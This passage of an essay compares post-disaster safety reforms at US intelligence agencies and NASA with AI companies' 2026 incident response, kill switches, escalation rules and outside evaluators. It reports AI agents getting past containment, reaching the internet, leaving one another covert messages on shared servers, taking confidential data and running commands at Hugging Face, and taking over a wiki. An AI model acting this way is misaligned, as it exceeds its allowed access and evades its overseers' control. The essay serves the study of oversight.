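The 9/11 Commission regularly asked witnesses, "Who is the quarterback?" By 2004 officials were passing on nearly every reported threat, even to the president. But CIA headquarters had two centres for combining such reports, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security each had analysts doing similar work, and there weren't enough experienced people to staff them all.

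The Commission proposed a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), staffed from the various agencies, under a new national intelligence director. It gave the example of the NSA learning that a suspected terrorist was travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The centre's analysts would work out who he was and where he might go next. The centre would then assign tasks to the CIA, border officials and the FBI, and would be accountable for tracking the case.

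The agencies would still carry out the operations. The Commission worried about bodies with "great nominal authority and little real power", so it wanted the centre's head to have a say in who ran counterterrorism at the CIA and the FBI. Congress wrote both new offices into law in December 2004 but left out that power. The intelligence director's authority was also limited. When Dennis Blair held the post in 2009, he tried to choose who would represent US intelligence in some foreign capitals, but the CIA objected and the White House sided with the CIA.

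That November a Nigerian banker told the US embassy in Abuja that his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, had fallen under the influence of extremists in Yemen. The embassy reported this, and NCTC staff added the son to their central database, which held about 550,000 names. Nobody moved him to the no-fly list, which had fewer than 4,000 names. Someone at the embassy misspelled his name, so a check failed to show that he held a US visa. Other reports in government files gave part of his name and described planning by al Qaeda's branch in Yemen. On 25 December Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner carrying nearly 300 people to Detroit. The bomb caught fire but didn't explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

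In May 2010, the Senate Intelligence Committee published findings that listed fourteen points of failure across the State Department, the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the NCTC. Congress had created the NCTC as the main body for analysing terrorism intelligence, yet the Committee found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats. It also found that the NCTC was not adequately organized for its job.

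The father's warning reached the hub, but the news of Mihdhar's visa had stayed inside the CIA. The reform had therefore done more to improve information sharing than to make someone responsible for each case. Early in 2010 the NCTC set up a "pursuit group" to follow up leads that might otherwise lapse. This was closer to what the Commission had wanted, but years without a similar attack would not prove that it worked, because such attacks were rare anyway. An AI company could repeat the earlier mistake if it sent every odd test result to a central safety team but assigned nobody to follow each one up.

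Wide sharing also made large leaks possible. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports, which WikiLeaks began publishing in 2010. The State Department had made the cables available to other agencies through a database on a military network. Patrick Kennedy, a senior State Department official, told a Senate committee in 2011 that each receiving agency was responsible for controlling its own users. His department had therefore relied on other agencies to prevent misuse. After the leak, it cut off the network's access to the database. AI companies face a similar risk when they share reports of unrepaired weaknesses, which should go quickly to the few people who can act on them.

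### An independent safety office at NASA

NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and the joint did not cause another accident. NASA's organizational changes were less successful. On the Rogers Commission's advice, it created a safety office at headquarters whose head reported directly to the administrator. But that office did not control the safety staff at the field centres, who got much of their funding from the programmes they were checking. In 1990 congressional auditors recommended that NASA fund safety work centrally. In 2003 the board investigating the loss of Columbia found that the shuttle's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme.

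During Columbia's last flight, safety staff attended the managers' meetings but contributed little. An analysis of the foam strike using a computer model called Crater reassured the managers. In *NASA Cultures*, a group of papers by Vaughan and two other scholars, the historian of technology Brown finds that the Boeing engineers who ran the model did not know its limits. An independent safety office could have helped by testing the model, but it would have needed its own specialists.

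The accident board concluded that the organizational causes of Columbia's loss were rooted in the shuttle programme's "history and culture". Vaughan, who largely wrote the chapter of the board's report comparing Columbia with Challenger, thinks that organizations usually repair the technical fault and correct the people involved, but leave the rest of the system alone. A safety office could not change the budgets and schedules that came partly from the White House and Congress. She also points out that there was a trail of memos raising concerns about the O-rings before Challenger, but none about the foam before Columbia's last flight. Safety staff who relied on written objections would therefore have learned little about the foam problem.

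The board asked for a technical authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up under its chief engineer, and later moved much of the work to the field centres. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against the next launch because foam might still come off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could have taken refuge on the International Space Station. The shuttle flew safely on 4 July.

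The new arrangement got the objection to the person who could stop the launch, which had not happened the night before Challenger launched. Griffin then took the risk knowingly. The safe landing does not show whether his decision was wise.

The later flight record is weak evidence of whether the reform made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew. But it had lost two crews in the first 113 missions, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was (111/113)^22, or about 68 per cent. It had also flown 87 missions safely between the two accidents, while the weaknesses in its safety organization persisted.

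### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a test

In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". It promised to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, both of which an internal team had seen in late May. OpenAI also promised to name the teams that must join a response, and to say who may pause work, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart.

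Most of this was still a plan. OpenAI described it as an addition to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has sections on responding to incidents and allocating responsibility. Whether the new version works will depend on whether on-call staff know what it allows them to do.

Under a more specific OpenAI rule, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity when they receive a severe alert about it, unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas Robert Lund at Thiokol had found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail.

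The rule might not have stopped the test on 27 June, though, if the responders thought network scanning was normal for a hacking test. If staff can call expected behaviour a false positive, they can still misclassify a real problem and keep a test running. The rule could also produce many needless pauses. OpenAI has published no figures on how often staff have used the rule.

OpenAI separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find something worrying. Together, the two limits allow about an hour before a pause. That would have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, because about eleven and a half hours passed between the agents first obtaining confidential data there and first running commands on its machines. But this assumes that the monitors would have noticed the agents obtaining the data.

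In November OpenAI introduced a system for carrying out a decision to stop a research job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt the job's model output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job receives an identification number, and the software running the model checks with a central service whether the job may continue. If the central service fails, the software refuses all requests. The program that started the job may keep running, but it gets no more model output.

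This would have helped more on 19 July, when responders took hours to begin stopping the evaluation, than on 27 June, when they advised that it did not have to stop. The 35 seconds begin only after a person decides to intervene or a monitoring system triggers the intervention. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor figures on how often it has used the kill switch.

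The best evidence that OpenAI will now stop its own work is a pause in September. On 20 September its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. An eleven-day pause is expensive, so it is better evidence than a written rule. But governments and the press were watching closely at the time, and the incident also shows that the company's containment still had a gap two months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

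The November account says that teams of OpenAI's models now try to break out of its test environments, and that work pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet. The breakout attempts address the assumption behind the 7 July restart, that the rebuilt server would contain the agents. The account also says that models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release.

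A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". Raj reports that by November every research job that used agents had to be linked to an approved safety case. It is unclear how demanding these safety cases are, and they could become as routine as NASA's waivers for critical shuttle parts.

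### Reporting and outside evaluators

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, lets any employee report behaviour that does not look like a security breach for safety and alignment teams to investigate. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. More complex cases have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face intrusion would have been one of these complex cases.

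OpenAI published six reports with the framework. One described models using a software repository as a message board. An employee who saw the same behavior today could compare it with that report, but would still have to think it worth reporting. Technical staff then decide what becomes public, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Disputes go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is also internal.

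Some incidents go undisclosed by choice rather than because of poor communication. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a disused German wiki that spring and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The new framework includes a category for such cases, but the company still decides whether to publish them.

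In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had also slowed some work, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks. As with OpenAI, this shows that the company was willing to stop some work after an incident had become public, but not how well its staff will handle the next early sign of trouble.

In September Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will review OpenAI's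 alignment tests and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

These evaluators can catch mistakes that OpenAI's own researchers share, but they are less likely to find a warning that never got from one team to another. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which repeats a report by the US broadcaster NPR, quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these arrangements.

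The terms also limit what the public will learn. Apollo has six people on site for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked to study internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example, but the first phase does not cover this.

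Mowshowitz also reports objections from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. They had been closely involved in METR's earlier review and say the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They have reason to resent OpenAI, but the published restrictions support part of their complaint. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about talking to evaluators.

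### An illustration for one capability evaluation

An easier measure is to write down, before a test starts, what each group assumes about the others. In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) recommends giving each boundary between teams an owner, a signal that triggers a response and someone with authority to act. Iyer argues that the worst failures occur where one team treats another's uncertain output as fact, and gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that treated people's averaged income as their actual income and demanded about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts.

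Iyer compared only modelled teams, and the main result depends on assuming that the boundaries have no named owners. The paper therefore gives a reason to try the method but no evidence that it prevents accidents.

The following table is an invented illustration, not any company's procedure. It covers an evaluation of a model's hacking ability with some safeguards removed.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Who tests it | Signal that it is false | Who must be told | Who can stop the test |
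|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test machines cannot reach the internet | Evaluation team, when it removes safeguards | Security engineer, before the start and after every repair | Any connection to an outside address | Security and alignment staff on call, and any contractor | Security responder |
| Agents cannot leave one another messages | Evaluation team and security engineers | Alignment researcher, by leaving a harmless note on each shared server | An agent in one run reads a note from another | Security and alignment staff on call | Security or alignment responder |
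| The model did not practise escaping during training | Security engineers, when they choose the barriers | Alignment researcher, by searching training records | Agents probed the network during training | Security engineers and evaluation lead | Evaluation lead |
| Agents can solve each task with the tools provided | Evaluation team | Engineer from another team, by trying a sample | Agents look for answers elsewhere | Evaluation lead and alignment staff | Evaluation lead |
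| The monitor will raise an alarm | Everyone who takes silence as good news | Security tester, by staging a harmless forbidden action | No alarm within five minutes | Security staff on call | Security responder, or an automatic stop |
| Staff can alert an affected organization within a day | Executives who approve the test | Policy adviser, through a practice call | Nobody with authority answers | Head of security | Policy adviser, until staff find a working contact |

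Anyone listed in the last column can stop the test without asking permission. The evaluation lead can restart it only after security and alignment staff have both rechecked the failed assumption and agreed in writing.

With the table, staff have a simpler question to answer than whether something is dangerous. The people who saw the message board in late May would only have had to recognize that the second assumption was false, and the responders of 27 June would have had clear authority to stop the run. In the 2009 airliner case, by contrast, many people had a piece of the evidence, but none of them had a rule requiring someone to act on it.

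But anyone writing this table now knows what happened in July. Few people would have thought to include the second row before the first agents left notes on the server. A checklist based on the last incident may not cover the next one, so someone outside the evaluation team should be asked what is missing.

### What the exercise costs and what it leaves untouched

Suppose four people spend half a day agreeing on the table, and each of the six tests takes one person a day. One evaluation then takes eight person-days, so a company that runs 50 a year would need 400 person-days, or about two full-time staff. It could avoid much of this work by reusing tests, but only for parts of the system that had not changed.

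Interrupted work could cost more. If monitors raise 40 severe alerts a week and staff cannot dismiss four of them within half an hour, they will have to pause work four times a week. After a few months of false alarms, staff may start dismissing alerts too quickly. The company would then need to record why staff dismissed each alert and have someone else check a sample.

The exercise works best against unchecked assumptions and information that nobody passes on. It also reduces diffusion of responsibility, because a named person is responsible for each test. Misclassifying an incident does less harm, because the same people must hear about a false assumption however the incident is classified.

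It does less about structural secrecy. An executive who sees only "six of six checks passed" will not know that one check covered only one of twenty servers. Practical drift could also return if teams copy last month's table without repeating the tests. Before work with a contractor begins, the developer has to negotiate a right to inspect the test machines. No company's table can cover risks that fall between whole research fields.

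Pressure from a deadline or a competitor would also remain. An executive could overrule the responder who stopped a test, as Griffin overruled his two advisers in 2006. The company would at least have a record of who made that decision and what they knew.
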